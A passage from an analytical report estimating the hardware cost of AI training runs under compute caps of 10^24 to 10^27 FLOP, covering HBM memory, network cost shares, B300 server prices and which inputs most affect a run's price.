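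Faster processors could lower the cost of memory much further. All these calculations assume that a chip needs eight stacks to do today's amount of arithmetic. If arithmetic units were infinitely fast as well as free, a developer would need only enough memory to hold the training data in use and deliver it on time. The large matrix multiplication in the 91-billion-parameter example does about 2,730 FLOP per byte. At that ratio, with memory reaching 30% of its peak bandwidth, a 10^24 FLOP run would need about 160 stacks of HBM3E for 90 days, instead of the 1,144 on 143 B300s. The 160 stacks would hold 5.8 TB, four times what the weights, gradients and optimizer state take up, and would cost about $7,000 for the run at 2027 prices. The links between chips would have to be far faster than today's.

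### The cost of the links between chips

Epoch AI's estimates of accelerator component costs leave out network cards and switches. Prices for servers and whole data centres at least put an upper limit on what the network costs.

Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt comes to about $104,000 per accelerator, at 480 accelerators per megawatt. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* puts the median asking price of a new server with eight B300s at $544,280, or about $68,000 per accelerator, including the links inside the server. The remaining $36,000, about 35% of the total, has to cover the building, power, cooling and the network between servers.

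The network must therefore cost less than 35% of the total. The next table shows its cost spread over four years at two possible shares and at the 35% limit.

| Network's share of total cost | Cost per accelerator | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10,400 | $92,000 | $920,000 | $92 million |
| 20% | $20,800 | $180,000 | $1.8 million | $180 million |
| 35% | $36,000 | $320,000 | $3.2 million | $320 million |

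If the network's share is 10%, it costs as much as the accelerators' HBM would at $1,300 a stack. With only the network and HBM counted, a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $180,000.

These figures are rough. Huang's estimate is a round number for new data centres, and the server price is an asking price, which may be more than buyers pay. In June, Anue put the usual US price of such a server at about $400,000, which would leave more of the total for the network and the building.

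The share also depends on the size of the cluster. The 36 B300s that can finish a 10^24 FLOP run in a year fit into half of one 72-chip rack, so they need almost no network outside that rack. A cluster of 143,000 chips needs several layers of switches and many long cables. So the 10% row is probably too high for the smallest cap, and one of the higher rows may be closer for the largest cap.

### The inputs that matter most

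The next table compares how much each input can change the price of a 10^24 FLOP run on B300s, starting from the reserved rent of $5.02.

| Input | Range | Effect on rental price | Effect on memory-only floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 times higher | 1,000 times higher |
| Number format | 16-bit to 4-bit | down to a sixth | down to a sixth |
| Rental terms | cheapest five-year contract to November 28 price | 4.7 times from lowest to highest | none |
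| Reinforcement learning | none to half of the FLOP | 1.9 to 3 times higher | 1.9 to 3 times higher |
| Utilization in pretraining | 30 to 50% | 33% higher to 20% lower | 33% higher to 20% lower |
| HBM price per stack | $430 to $1,300 | 4 to 14% higher | 3 times higher |

Export controls can also affect the cost of a run more than the price of HBM does. Anue cites a Financial Times report from June that smugglers' customers in China were paying more than $1.1 million for a server with eight B300s. That is at least $87,000 more per accelerator than the usual US price, and this difference is over 15 times the $5,600 that a $700 rise per HBM stack would add.

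The choice of cap changes the price far more than any of these factors. Once negotiators have fixed the cap, the number format has the largest effect. A developer who can train in a 4-bit format needs a sixth as many chips, so its memory bill would fall by half even if the price of HBM tripled.
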